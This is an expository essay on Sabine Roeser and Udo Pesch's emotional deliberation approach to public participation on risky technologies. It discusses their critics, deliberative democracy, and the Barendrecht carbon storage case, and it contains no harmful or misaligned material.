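# Sabine Roeser's emotional deliberation approach to public participation on technological risk

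## Why Roeser treats emotions as a source of insight into risk

Emotional deliberation is a way to hold public discussions about risky technologies such as nuclear power or genetic modification. Participants say what they feel about the technology, ask what values or beliefs lie behind the feeling, and examine both critically. Sabine Roeser, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, and her colleague Udo Pesch set out a procedure for it in *An emotional deliberation approach to risk* (2016). They think it would make decisions about technology fairer and morally better. Their case for morally better decisions depends on a philosophical claim Roeser has defended since the mid-2000s, that emotions can give people insight into whether a risk is acceptable.

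Roeser and Pesch want to resolve a familiar stalemate in debates about technology. Supporters of a technology, often experts, cite studies that find it safe. Opponents, often members of the public, have less access to the science and no authority to make scientific claims, and the experts dismiss their worries as emotional and therefore uninformed. Roeser and Pesch list nuclear energy, shale gas, nanotechnology, genetic modification and carbon capture and storage (burying carbon dioxide underground) as recent cases.

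### The technocratic and populist approaches

In *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, Roeser says that policymakers usually respond to such a stalemate in one of two ways. In what she calls the technocratic approach, they follow the quantitative evidence and dismiss public anxiety as irrelevant. In the populist approach, they accept the will of the public as final, either on democratic principle or for practical reasons. She thinks both groups assume that emotions are irrational and that nobody can reason with them. Technocrats therefore conclude that officials should ignore the emotions, while populists conclude that officials should obey them, and neither group asks what people are angry about.

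Roeser's 2012 handbook chapter, *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, describes a Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide that met with both responses to public emotion. In Roeser's account, experts told the residents of Barendrecht that storage there carried no risk, and dismissed their concerns as emotional. When resistance grew too strong, the planners turned to the thinly populated province of Groningen. People there objected from the start, and politicians dropped the plan before anyone had properly debated it.

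Her other example of populism is Germany's response to the Fukushima reactor accident of March 2011. In *Uncertainty risk and moral emotions*, an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser writes that the German government decided at once to end its nuclear programme, "without any public debate". This is wrong, because Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades. Schreurs (2014), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, describes a ten-year campaign that stopped a reactor at Wyhl, the Green Party's entry into parliament in 1983, and a 2001 law requiring all reactors to close over about two decades. In 2010 a new government extended each reactor's life by 8 to 14 years, and hundreds of thousands of people protested.

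After the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which worked from 4 April to 28 May 2011. On 28 April it heard from about 30 speakers from energy companies, consumer groups, and science and environmental organisations in a day-long session broadcast live on television and the internet, as DW reported in *Ethical question* (2011). The head of the energy company E.ON warned the commission against a rash exit from nuclear power. The commission's report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), put society's value judgements ahead of technical and economic considerations, and discussed the conflict between people who reject nuclear power categorically and people who weigh it against the alternatives. Roeser finds this kind of explicit argument about values missing in populism.

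A weaker complaint still holds. The commission acknowledged "considerable time pressure", and according to DW its job was to work out how long the exit would take, so the direction was already settled. The speakers on 28 April represented expertise and organised interests, not a cross-section of citizens. Still, the commission's deadline of about ten years was close to the one in the 2001 law. The government made a hurried decision after a very long public argument, and mostly returned to a timetable it had abandoned the year before. Groningen is a better example of what Roeser means.

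### Slovic's findings and dual process theory

Roeser builds on the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic, who in the 1970s began studying how laypeople perceive risk. Roeser reports that when Slovic and his colleagues asked people to estimate the annual deaths from an activity or technology, laypeople came close to the experts, but their answers diverged sharply when asked how risky the same things were. Experts treated the two questions as nearly the same, while laypeople did not. Slovic's group eventually listed 18 further considerations behind the lay answers, including whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether its burdens and benefits fall fairly, and whether the harm would come in a single catastrophe. Philosophers writing about the ethics of risk raise much the same points. Laypeople may therefore have had a different and richer idea of risk, rather than a mistaken one.

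Later studies found that feelings, dread in particular, strongly influence lay judgements of risk. Slovic and his colleagues named this the affect heuristic, in which people judge a hazard by the feeling it arouses instead of working through the evidence. Most researchers in the field interpret the finding through dual process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. On this theory, the mind has a fast, intuitive and error-prone system and a slow, analytical and more reliable one. Researchers usually place emotion in the first. Slovic therefore wants "risk as analysis" to correct "risk as feeling". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that fear makes people neglect probabilities, and he wants cost-benefit analysis to correct this.

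So there is a puzzle. Lay judgements seemed to contain ethical insight, and then they turned out to be emotional, which on the standard view makes them suspect. Roeser keeps both findings and drops the standard view. Laypeople notice unfairness and lack of consent, she argues, *because* they respond emotionally, whereas experts who rely on quantitative methods are likelier to miss such things. (Slovic is closer to her than this makes it sound. He and his colleagues also say that emotions show people what they value.)

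Roeser's claim that emotions make laypeople care about fairness goes further than the studies, which establish only that laypeople care about fairness when they judge risks and that feelings influence those judgements. Experts might leave fairness out simply because their profession defines risk as a probability of harm. Roeser therefore needs an independent account of what emotions are to support her reading.

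### From feelings to values

The conventional measure of risk multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. By this measure, a nuclear power plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people is as risky as a stretch of road that kills one person every year, since the expected toll of each is one death a year. Roeser denies that this makes them morally equal. Engineers can keep improving the road, but a meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun, and later generations may suffer from it. It also matters who bears the danger, who benefits, whether anyone agreed to it, and whether someone was negligent. Cost-benefit analysis leaves these things out because it looks only at the total, and utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total benefit, is criticised for the same reason.

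Roeser next draws on the cognitive theory of emotions, which holds that an emotion contains a judgement or perception of value as well as a feeling. Her example is guilt, which requires pangs but also the belief that one has done something wrong, and that belief can be true or false. The philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Robert Solomon defend versions of this view, as do psychologists such as Nico Frijda. If they are right, it makes sense to ask whether an emotion is correct, unlike a bodily sensation such as a headache.

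Finally, Roeser and Pesch pair particular emotions with particular values. Fear and worry can indicate that a technology threatens people's well-being, while enthusiasm can indicate that it would improve their well-being. Sympathy and empathy help people see whether risks and benefits are distributed fairly. Indignation can indicate that someone has violated others' autonomy by imposing a risk on them against their will. Roeser and Pesch support these pairings with Roeser's earlier philosophical papers, not with measurements of what frightened or indignant people care about, so the pairings are best treated as suggestions about which values might lie behind an emotion.

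Roeser acknowledges that fear and disgust are the hardest emotions for her account to handle. They can alert people to something morally important, but they can also come from phobia or prejudice. People who fear flying, for example, often stay afraid however much evidence they see that it is safe. But Roeser also cites a 2007 survey in which scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, and she attributes their fear to their better understanding of the technology. That is plausible, though a survey of worries can't show whether the worry produced any insight or merely followed from it.

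### What Damasio's patients lost

Roeser's main scientific evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients whose characters changed after brain damage. In Roeser's summary, they no longer felt emotions, yet they still did as well on IQ tests and knew in the abstract that one should not lie, steal or kill. But they could no longer make sensible decisions in actual situations. They became rude and inconsiderate, and in the Iowa gambling task, a laboratory card game, they took risks that other people find unacceptable. Roeser concludes that concrete moral judgement requires emotion.

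Roeser wrongly attributes the condition to damage to the amygdala, and her 2012 chapter places the amygdala in the prefrontal cortex, though it lies deep in the temporal lobe. According to the review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, the patients in the original gambling study, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues published in 1994, had lesions of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The mistake does not defeat her argument, because in Damasio's theory that region brings emotional signals to bear on decisions.

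But the gambling results are less direct evidence than she suggests. Bechara's team considered whether the patients might be unusually drawn to rewards, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to future consequences. The researchers then changed the game so that the penalty came immediately and the reward later. Healthy players still shifted towards the good decks and the patients still did not. This favours the third explanation, since a player who craved rewards or was insensitive to punishment should have done well in the reversed game. Poor foresight about winnings is quite different from an inability to see that a risk is unfair. And if the patients kept their abstract moral knowledge, their case is better evidence about everyday conduct than about judging where a country should put waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years.

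In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, a reply to critics of her 2018 book of the same name, Roeser (2020) gives emotion a role alongside empirical knowledge and logical reasoning. Empirical knowledge is needed to get the facts of a situation right, and logical reasoning to keep the argument consistent and find general patterns. Emotion lets people recognise what matters morally, understand what it means to those affected, and extend compassion from those close to them to strangers. Each can go wrong and needs its own kind of check, since logic alone cannot establish, for example, how often a valve fails.

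### Whether anyone can tell which emotions are right

The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm, one of the critics in that exchange, accepts that emotions may inform people about a concrete situation in front of them. But decisions about risk usually concern harms that have not happened, often to people nobody can yet identify. She argues that an emotion can then respond only to the case as someone has described it, so the description has already fixed much of what will seem important. Roeser replies that people also respond emotionally to complex and distant situations, that abstraction itself loses some understanding, and that hard cases make every human faculty less reliable. She concedes that emotions would not be equally reliable in concrete and abstract cases. Her reply does not answer the point about description. If a plant's operator and its opponents each write an account of the same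 risk, readers of the two accounts may feel quite different things, partly because of how the accounts are written. Hearing several accounts side by side, which Roeser favours, would help.

Hayenhjelm also asks what makes one emotional response correct and another mistaken. Roeser answers that the standard is moral truth. As a moral realist, she holds that moral truths exist whatever anyone believes. She is also an intuitionist, so she thinks people grasp some of these truths directly, without inferring them from other beliefs, and in her version of intuitionism the intuitions are typically emotions. Our access to moral truths is fallible, she says, as it would be if we relied on reason alone. She thinks people should deliberate and explore one another's viewpoints when they disagree, and be humble even when they agree, because they may share an error.

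This answer is fair, since nobody has a simple test for moral truth, but it only defines correctness. If one neighbour is indignant about a wind farm and another is indignant about the people blocking it, the definition doesn't help them find out which of them is right. In the 2012 chapter, Roeser admits that there is no obvious equivalent, for misguided emotions, of spectacles for poor eyesight. Her remedy is further emotional reflection, including how people feel about their own feelings, together with facts and argument.

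Nyholm (2020), in *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, thinks Roeser could avoid much of this trouble. He extracts from her book the short argument that we should consult our emotions in ethical reasoning because they point us towards our values, and ethical reasoning should use the full range of our values. This argument doesn't require emotions to perceive moral features of the world, a view that, on his reading of the literature, even most published moral realists reject. Roeser concedes that one can accept her claims about emotion and risk without moral realism, but she keeps it because she thinks it protects ethics from relativism. In her view, a racist can argue consistently from the premise that people do not have equal worth, and we can call him mistaken, rather than just different, only if there is a moral truth that he gets wrong.

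Nyholm's argument is stronger than Roeser's here. The realists he prefers also believe that the racist is mistaken. They deny only that anyone *perceives* the mistake through a special kind of experience, and Roeser's example doesn't show that anyone does. But Nyholm's short argument also has a weakness. He says that emotions clarify our values over time, and he allows that intense feeling on a single occasion can hide some of them. A public meeting about a waste site is a single occasion, and often an intense one, so his defence works best when participants have time to examine what they feel.

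Dylan Evans, a behavioural scientist, is the harshest of the three critics. In *Emotions as Aids and Obstacles in Thinking About Risky Technologies* (2010), he calls Roeser's case for moral realism circular because it infers moral truths from our intuition that certain practices are wrong, which assumes that intuitions are a guide to moral truth. Roeser had described this step as an inference to the best explanation, which Evans dismisses as a relabelling. He treats an emotion as evidence about the person who has it. Someone who fears genetically modified crops probably worries about harm; someone angry about them may think large corporations are profiting at the expense of small farmers; someone disgusted may object to tampering with creation. Once we know the concern, he says, the moral part is over, and what remains is to estimate by statistics alone how likely the feared outcome is.

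Roeser can agree with Evans about the statistics, since she too leaves matters of fact to empirical knowledge. But Evans leaves out the moral questions that statistics can't answer. If the figures show that the new crop will very probably enrich the corporations and ruin some farmers, people still have to decide whether that is unjust and whether cheaper food would make up for it. Evans also believes that emotion produces a "luddite bias", which makes people focus too much on a technology's harms relative to its benefits. Yet one of his remedies is to call up an opposing emotion, such as compassion for the hungry people whom the crops might feed, which is surprisingly close to what Roeser recommends.

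### Necessary or only important

In 2016 Roeser and Pesch wrote that risk emotions are "necessary in order to grasp" the ethical aspects of risk, but in 2020 Roeser told Hayenhjelm that she argues for the "importance of emotions rather than necessity". The later remark is about her book, so strictly speaking she has not retracted the sentence in the paper, but the book and the paper present the same theory. Earlier in the same reply, she still says that moral understanding needs emotion and that observation and logic cannot replace it, though she allows that purely rational moral intuitions may exist. Perhaps she means that a person could reach the right verdict on a risk without feeling anything, for instance by applying a rule, and still not fully understand why it matters. That position would be coherent, but it differs from the 2016 claim.

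The proposal to invite emotions into public meetings needs only the weaker claim that emotions often bring out values nobody would otherwise have mentioned, and that people can examine them once they are in the open. The claim that emotions are necessary for noticing these values is much harder to defend, and a moderator doesn't need it, since a calm resident who points out that nobody asked the neighbourhood has noticed the same violation of autonomy as an indignant one. But if emotion is one route to these values among several, Roeser and Pesch have to show that it works better than asking people what they think is unfair.

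## How the proposal relates to deliberative democracy

Since the 1960s, researchers and governments have developed many methods for involving the public in policy. Roeser and Pesch call the ones that deal with risk participatory risk assessment. In a focus group, a moderator leads a few stakeholders through a planned discussion to learn their preferences and opinions. In a citizens' jury, ordinary citizens give officials informed advice on a policy decision. In a consensus conference, a group of citizens holds a public inquiry to assess a controversial technology. Supporters of these methods argue that people should have a say in risks they will live with, and that locals know things about a place that outside experts don't. Roeser and Pesch agree, but they think the methods handle emotion badly, a fault they trace to deliberative democracy.

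Deliberative democracy is the theory that political decisions are legitimate when they result from citizens exchanging reasons and being open to changing their views. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) laid its foundations. O'Neill (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Deliberation*, contrasts it with the view that democracy adds up the preferences people already have. A government that took that view would decide whether to build a waste site by counting the votes for and against, whereas under deliberative democracy the residents would first hear one another's reasons, and some of them may change their minds. Hoggett and Thompson (2002), in *Toward a Democracy of the Emotions*, explain that the theory appeals to theorists of societies whose members disagree deeply because citizens who have played a full part in the debate should support the outcome even if they dislike some of its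 details.

### The charge of rationalism

Roeser and Pesch's diagnosis amounts to the following argument:

1. Participatory methods ignore emotion or treat it as a disturbance.
2. They do so because they inherit an ideal of reasoning from deliberative theory, in which participants set aside their own needs, desires and feelings.
3. People without training in this detached style cannot take part on equal terms, and the discussion misses values that people notice through emotion.
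4. So participatory methods shut out some of the people and values they exist to include, and they need a theory of democracy that makes room for emotion.

As evidence that participatory approaches neglect emotion, Roeser and Pesch point out that advocates of participation write about "social learning", "local knowledge" and "lay expertise" but hardly mention emotion. This is evidence about the literature more than about practice. A good focus-group moderator may well ask a worried participant what worries her, without having any theory about emotion. Roeser and Pesch's one worked example, at Barendrecht, was a public meeting with ministers on a stage, not a citizens' jury or a consensus conference.

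The claim that participatory methods inherited their neglect of emotion from deliberative theory is the weakest part of the argument. Roeser and Pesch make it cautiously, saying only that the neglect "may find its root" in the theory. But they also note that deliberative theorists don't discuss participatory methods and that writers on participatory methods don't discuss deliberative theory. They date the methods from the 1960s, while the deliberative theorists they cite wrote mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. Perhaps both groups absorbed the suspicion of emotion that Roeser finds among psychologists of risk. The origin of the neglect makes little practical difference, since a moderator who cuts off angry speakers should stop doing so regardless of where she learned it.

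### Detached argument and the people it silences

In discussing the ideal of detached reasoning, Roeser and Pesch rely on the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, particularly her essay *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* (1985). *Interactive universalism, the concrete other, and discourse ethics* (Abbott, 2023) explains that seeing someone as a generalised other means seeing a person with the same rights and capacity for justice as everyone else, while seeing her as a concrete other means seeing an individual with a particular history, needs and limitations. Benhabib criticises much moral theory for considering only the generalised other. In a family quarrel, for example, one person may see a lack of generosity where the other sees a legitimate right to refuse, and nobody can settle the matter without knowing them. Similarly, in a dispute about risk, residents may accept that some town must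 take the waste but still be bitter because theirs already has the refinery.

However, Benhabib is hard to cite in support of an alternative to deliberative democracy. Fraser (1986), in *Toward a Discourse Ethic of Solidarity*, a reply to the essay, identifies Benhabib's opponents as the philosopher John Rawls and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In their models, one person reasoning alone works out what everyone could accept. Benhabib wants to correct this detachment with more deliberation, in the form of dialogue between actual people. Hoggett and Thompson cite her as an advocate of deliberative democracy.

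Roeser and Pesch also cite O'Neill for the view that deliberative approaches are too rationalistic, but he mainly criticises the versions that descend from Kant, including those of Habermas and Rawls. People in a public debate have to judge whose testimony to believe, and they appeal to one another's emotions. O'Neill thinks nobody can or should remove either practice from debate. He defends both with an account of rhetoric taken from Aristotle, and concludes that they are compatible with the values behind the deliberative model.

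The claim about silencing comes from Hoggett and Thompson, whom Roeser and Pesch cite for the view that the demand for detached argument excludes working-class communities from the start. Fraser suggests this could happen because dominant groups have readier access to the vocabularies, styles of argument and even gestures that a society associates with authority. Everyone else can either adopt that idiom and distort their own experience, or keep their own idiom and go unheard. For example, a mother who tells a hearing "you'd never put it next to your own kids" is making the same point about fairness as a consultant who describes an inequitable distribution of risk, but the consultant's wording is more likely to be recorded in the minutes.

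Inviting emotion would not necessarily make participation more equal. In *Recognizing the Emotion Work in Deliberation*, a qualitative study, Saam (2018) describes the effort and skill it takes to express emotion in such discussions. People bring different amounts of what she calls emotional capital, and she found that emphasizing this work tends to reproduce inequalities. A qualitative study can't establish how often this happens, but hers does undermine the assumption that emotional speech is equally open to everyone. The consultant may also tell the more moving story. Thompson and Hoggett (2001), who made the silencing claim, were not simply optimistic about emotion either. In *The emotional dynamics of deliberative democracy*, they warned that every group has emotional dynamics that threaten its deliberation. Roeser and Pesch's best answer is probably that a moderator can help people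 say what lies behind a feeling, though a moderator could do as much for people who struggle with detached argument.

### Hall, Kingston and Nussbaum

Roeser and Pesch then turn to political theorists who give emotion a larger place. In their summary, Cheryl Hall starts from the common idea that democracy needs citizens with educated minds. Drawing on Plato, Rousseau and feminist writers, she adds that citizens need educated passions too. She wants people to learn to form and change their emotions, and to acquire a "passion for democracy" that makes them engage with other people's perspectives. Roeser and Pesch connect this with second-order emotions, or emotions about one's own emotions. For example, someone who feels ashamed of her anger at the newcomers next door has begun to question that anger.

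Hall admits that educating people's passions could turn into manipulating them. Roeser and Pesch repeat the warning without saying how to tell the two apart, although they also mention writers who would use the public's emotions to win acceptance for a technology. One reasonable test is whether the organisers would accept either result. Suppose a power company shows residents a film about hospital patients who depend on a steady electricity supply, but nothing about the families who would live beside the reactor. The patients are real and sympathy for them is appropriate, but the company fails the test because it plainly wants one answer.

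Rebecca Kingston wants political deliberation to include art and other forms of exchange as well as argument. Roeser and Pesch like this because conventional debate consists mainly of data and deductive argument, which often leave the underlying values unstated and shut out people with little access to either. A song or a photograph may make a council notice who will live with a risk, but to reach a decision the council must still weigh that against the drawbacks of the alternatives, and explain its reasoning in words to people whom the song did not move.

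Roeser and Pesch take from Martha Nussbaum the idea that people can expand their "circle of concern" to humanity as a whole. They need this idea because risks cross borders and last for generations, while much of their account of citizenship rests on affection between members of a community. That affection may make a close-knit town more willing to send its waste elsewhere. Roeser and Pesch cite work by Slovic to answer that people do care about distant strangers, as long as someone presents the strangers' fate in a way that stirs emotion. This condition is significant, and Hayenhjelm's point about descriptions applies fully here, because future generations can't come to the meeting and participants' feelings for them will depend on how somebody describes them.

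### Neblo's defence of Habermas

All this requires an alternative to deliberative theory only if the theory excludes emotion. Neblo (2020), in *Impassioned Democracy*, calls the accusation that Habermas neglects emotion "demonstrably false". He thinks the critics have misunderstood the word "reason", taking it in its everyday sense as the opposite of passion, when deliberative democrats contrast it with arbitrary power. For them, a decision goes wrong when powerful interests override the debate, and a speaker with a good point can be angry without threatening reason.

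Neblo's main evidence is a passage in which Habermas writes that feelings seem to do for the moral justification of actions what perceptions do for the justification of facts. On this analogy, people without feelings would have nothing to reason about morally, just as scientists without observations would have nothing to theorise about. Neblo's earlier draft of *Impassioned Democracy* also quotes Habermas as counting indignation, contempt, shame and guilt among moral utterances, because they express implicit judgments. This view is very close to the cognitive theory of emotions, and Roeser draws the same analogy with perception. Almonacid Díaz reads Habermas similarly in *Moral Sentiments in Habermas's Discourse Ethics*. Rawls, too, described his theory of justice as a theory of our moral sentiments.

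So the sweeping form of the charge is wrong about Habermas, its most famous target. But Neblo's defence is incomplete, because his quotations come from Habermas's moral theory, which Habermas keeps separate from his theory of law and democracy. Neblo says the political theory makes even more room for emotion. His reason is that political discussion has to influence institutions and emotional appeals tend to be influential, but an appeal can be influential without helping anyone to reason.

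Neblo also concedes that deliberative theorists have not worked out their views on emotion as rigorously as their other concepts, and a 2018 review of experiments on democratic deliberation doesn't contain the word "emotion". That is better evidence for Roeser and Pesch's complaint that emotion is neglected than most of what they cite. The critics' picture of calm deliberation also has some basis. Niemeyer says in *Wild Words and the Assault of Reason* that people once took calm as the ideal, and that the field has since opened up to rhetoric and other kinds of contribution.

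Neblo lists twelve roles that emotion can play in deliberation, and several bear directly on meetings about risk. Emotions can supply the material for discussion. In Oregon, a citizens' panel reviewing a proposal for mandatory minimum sentences for repeat drunk drivers heard a harrowing account from someone a drunk driver had hit. The panellists then worked to turn this and other stories into reasons for and against the proposal. Emotion can also serve as a check on the outcome. If participants feel uneasy about a conclusion they can't fault, they may have made a mistake, or a better-informed speaker may have bullied them into it. Laypeople can feel this unease when they argue with experts. Finally, people shut out of deliberation can recognise through their indignation that they have a claim, and their protest can make others pay attention. Roeser and Pesch say little about this last role,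 because their procedure concerns what happens once the participants have met.

Roeser and Pesch's recommendations are closer to Neblo's than their talk of alternatives implies. They take the ideal of a "power-free" dialogue from Habermas. They also take communicative rationality, reasoning that aims at mutual understanding and at coordinating people's actions through discussion, from the political theorist John Dryzek. They expect participants to state the values behind their emotions and to criticise them, as the Oregon panel did with the story of the crash. By 2020 Roeser was asking for an account of deliberative democracy "expanded with a role for emotions". Even "expanded" may be too strong, since Hall (2007) argues that deliberation already involves passion and that recognising this helps break down the opposition between reason and passion.

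The remaining difference is that Habermas ties the validity of a moral norm to what the people affected could agree on in a fair discussion, whereas Roeser, as a moral realist, thinks the truth about a risk doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. She sees discussion as a way to find that truth, which leaves open whether another way would work as well.

### Whether one wise person would be enough

In her commentary on Roeser's book, Hayenhjelm argues that if laypeople belong in decisions about risk because their emotions reveal moral truths, they belong there only as long as nobody else can supply the same insight. A single very competent moral agent, with the right emotional and rational capacities, might be sufficient. Experts could consult this person, or cultivate their own emotions, instead of involving the public. She thinks the democratic argument is stronger, since a decision can't be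 democratically legitimate without the people it affects. She also mentions contractualism, the theory that an action is right only if those affected could agree to it, which also rules out replacing the public with a wise adviser.

Roeser accepts the democratic reasons for public participation and adds her own. She argues that laypeople improve the moral judgement itself, and she concentrates on this epistemic reason because others usually overlook it. She grants that one agent could in theory grasp the moral truths, but says that in practice everyone needs other people to fine-tune their judgement. She is a pluralist about viewpoints and about the morally relevant features of a situation, but not about moral truth, since that would make her a relativist. On her view, many people may each see part of what matters about a risk, but there is still one correct answer about whether the risk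 is acceptable.

This is a good reply to the idea of the wise adviser. Benhabib, whom Abbott quotes, argues similarly that the more human perspectives we bring to a situation, the more likely we are to recognise what is morally important in it. An adviser who has never lived beside a chemical plant has to imagine what it is like and may well substitute her own reactions for the residents', so the obvious remedy is to ask them.

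But asking people is much less than giving them a part in the decision. The adviser could interview forty residents, listen carefully to their fears, and write an excellent report for a minister who then decides alone. The residents could object to this on democratic grounds, but on Roeser's epistemic reason they could object only if the interviews missed something that a joint discussion would have brought out. The democratic reason is also a reason to include residents who have nothing new to say, whereas on the epistemic reason alone the organisers could stop inviting people once the answers began to repeat.

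The democratic reason also has a limit, which Hayenhjelm doesn't discuss. It justifies giving residents a voice or a vote, but it doesn't explain why an engineer should learn anything from an angry speech, and officials could satisfy a weak version of it by holding a referendum with no discussion. Roeser needs the epistemic reason to explain why people should listen to one another's emotions, and the democratic one to explain why the people affected must be there. The two reasons can also conflict when organisers choose whom to invite. For a waste site, the democratic reason favours the few thousand people who live nearby, even if most of them share the same worry. The epistemic reason favours a more varied group, so organisers might invite a retired plant worker from another province before a fiftieth neighbour.

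## How an emotional deliberation would be run

Roeser and Pesch offer eight guidelines for running the meeting once the organisers have decided whom to invite. Organisers can use these as a standalone method or build them into an existing one, such as a citizens' jury. Four put the participants on an equal footing, three concern what people talk about, and the last covers the procedure as a whole.

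### An equal setting

Under the first two guidelines, experts listen as well as explain, and the meeting is set up for both. A small group sits at a round table. With a larger audience, the discussion leader and panellists ask the audience questions and write its ideas on a screen everyone can see. At the usual public meeting, experts instead address rows of anonymous residents from a stage, and anyone who wants to say they are frightened has to tell a panel that has just shown them graphs.

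Roeser and Pesch also want participants to answer one another instead of sending every remark through the discussion leader. The leader steps in when someone is disrespectful or dominates, and experts supply scientific information when it helps, but both should limit their contributions. The last guideline in this group is to convey respect. Laypeople know things from their jobs and their place in society that experts may overlook, and all citizens start out as equals on moral questions.

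Roeser and Pesch think that participants can correct one another's biased opinions more forcefully than an expert can. That is plausible in a mixed group, but where nearly everyone opposes a plan, the majority will do most of the correcting, and a resident who thinks the plan is fine may keep quiet. Experts who speak sparingly could also leave an obvious mistake uncorrected. Mistakes need correcting even when the correction embarrasses a popular speaker and may not feel constructive to anyone in the room.

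### Values, emotions and questions

The next three guidelines are to talk about values, talk about emotions and ask questions. Experts tend to steer a discussion towards the evidence, so somebody has to raise the moral issues deliberately. Officials often tell people that they respect their feelings but that they are scientifically wrong. Roeser and Pesch recommend that officials ask what the emotion is about, especially if it persists after people have heard the evidence. It may concern something the evidence doesn't address, such as whether the authorities can be trusted, and officials who avoid that subject seem to be hiding something.

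The moderator asks participants questions such as "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" Other questions ask them to consider the other side's viewpoint, or to say how they would solve the problem if they were in charge. Experts and politicians are asked these questions too, because Roeser and Pesch want the discussion to include the moral emotions of both groups. For example, an engineer may be proud of her design, or a minister may dread missing a climate target.

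### A clear procedure and the Barendrecht case

Under the eighth guideline, organisers must tell participants what will happen to their input, when and how, and the outcome must still be open. Roeser and Pesch's example of the opposite is the carbon storage plan at Barendrecht, a town of about 46,000 people near the port of Rotterdam. Shell wanted to store carbon dioxide in two depleted gas fields beneath the town, with a €30 million government grant. *Stakeholder participation practices and onshore CCS* (Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the events up to the end of 2009 from documents, nine interviews and visits to the town.

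Shell held its first public meeting in February 2008 and a second in April, when residents had more questions than Shell could answer in one evening. The municipality drew up its own long list of questions and hired four independent experts, paid by the national government, to answer them. But the municipality had very little formal power. It could grant only some local permits at the very end, and in March 2009 a change in the law allowed the Ministry of Economic Affairs to overrule it. The ministers approved the project on 18 November 2009 and came to the local theatre in December to explain their decision. The audience of 600 booed, whistled, and applauded speeches that called the process undemocratic. The discussion leader tried and failed to get people to take turns asking questions.

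According to Roeser and Pesch, the ministers began by telling the audience that they had already decided, so its views didn't really matter. Brunsting and colleagues report no such remark, though the dates support the claim that the decision had already been made. If the ministers did say this, they were at least clear about the procedure. But they failed to meet the other half of the guideline, an open outcome, which should have been offered in 2008.

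Roeser and Pesch also say that the hostile debate ultimately led to the plan's withdrawal, but the process was less direct than this suggests. Parliament backed the project in January 2010. The cabinet then fell over an unrelated matter, while the municipality and a residents' group lobbied national politicians, arguing that the plan had no local support. The next coalition agreed not to continue without such support, and the government cancelled the project in November 2010.

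The case is mixed evidence for the value of emotion. The municipality wanted to decide "not on emotions but on facts and figures". According to Brunsting and colleagues, it feared being called "emotional", a label people in the debate had used to dismiss worries about safety. Roeser would expect this of a technocratic debate. Yet the municipality still raised the moral objections, in sober language. It asked why the first such project on land had to go beneath a densely populated town, pointed out that Barendrecht had already accepted many infrastructure projects, and thought it unfair to pay a polluter with public money. These values were already public by early 2009, and the town mainly lacked the power to make anyone act on them.

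A later study, co-written by Pesch, comes closer to Roeser and Pesch's diagnosis. In *How stakeholder interactions can reduce space for moral considerations in decision making*, Cuppen, Brunsting and colleagues (2015) blame a "goal-rational" frame, which roughly means discussing how to reach a goal without reconsidering the goal itself. Within that frame, the parties could not deal with residents' concerns about the fairness of procedures and distribution. This supports the guideline about values more directly than the one about emotions.

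Roeser and Pesch suggest that residents' emotions were about the unfair procedure as well as the risk. Judging by the speeches in the theatre, they are right, but safety also mattered a great deal. In a survey of residents for CATO-2 (2012), a Dutch research programme on carbon storage, the measured factors together explained 53% of the variation in attitudes to the plan, and how safe people thought the storage was appears to have counted most. The researchers left worry out of the calculation, so the result is about opposition to the plan and doesn't show what made anyone angry. Still, a moderator who assumed that frightened residents were really talking about justice would probably have misunderstood many of them.

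### What a resident might mean by "I am afraid"

In this invented example, it is April 2008 and no decision has been made. A resident at a round table in Barendrecht says, "I am afraid." The moderator asks what she is afraid of, and she gives three answers over the evening.

She has heard that carbon dioxide is heavier than air, and she imagines it seeping into the cellar and suffocating her children in their sleep. Her fear rests on a belief about facts, so it may shrink or grow when a geologist tells her how likely a leak is, how much gas would reach the surface and whether anybody would notice in time.

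She also says that the town has already taken enough, and now it is getting Shell's waste. The government could not answer this with figures about leaks. It would have to explain why it chose Barendrecht, seriously consider other sites, or offer something in return, and it might find that it had no good explanation.

She also doesn't believe Shell would tell anyone if something went wrong. Better leaflets from Shell wouldn't help with that, but an independent monitor might, particularly if residents had a say in choosing it.

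The question about conditions helps the moderator tell these concerns apart. If she would worry less with someone other than Shell reading the instruments, she distrusts Shell. But if she would worry less with the gas somewhere else, she could be thinking of her children or the unfairness, and the moderator would have to ask whether she'd accept it beneath a different town.

Steinert and Roeser (2020), in *Emotions, values and technology*, distinguish emotions about a technology itself, about its use, and about the way somebody introduces it. The same emotion may be right about one of these and wrong about another. If the storage is safe, the resident's fear of a leak is mistaken, but her resentment at the choice of site may be justified. Steinert and Roeser also think it plausible that anger at the procedure spills over and makes the technology seem worse. The resident might then sincerely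 name the leak as her main worry when much of that worry came from the way Shell had treated the town, and asking her only one question would not bring that out.

### How participants criticise an emotion

These emotions are open to question, and one way to check them is against scientific information. Roeser says in her lecture slides, *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, that science and statistics have to inform moral emotions about risk, or people will neglect probabilities. Another way is to take someone else's perspective. The moderator could ask our resident how the plan looks to a family on a coast that is likely to flood. A third is to listen to the other participants, who may share her fear, or may have lived above a working gas field for years without thinking about it.

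People can also examine an emotion through a second-order emotion, which is an emotion about another emotion. Roeser and Pesch take this idea from the philosopher Michael Lacewing. For example, a man shouting at the experts may be embarrassed to notice that he is enjoying himself. His embarrassment gives him a reason to ask whether he is still angry about the gas.

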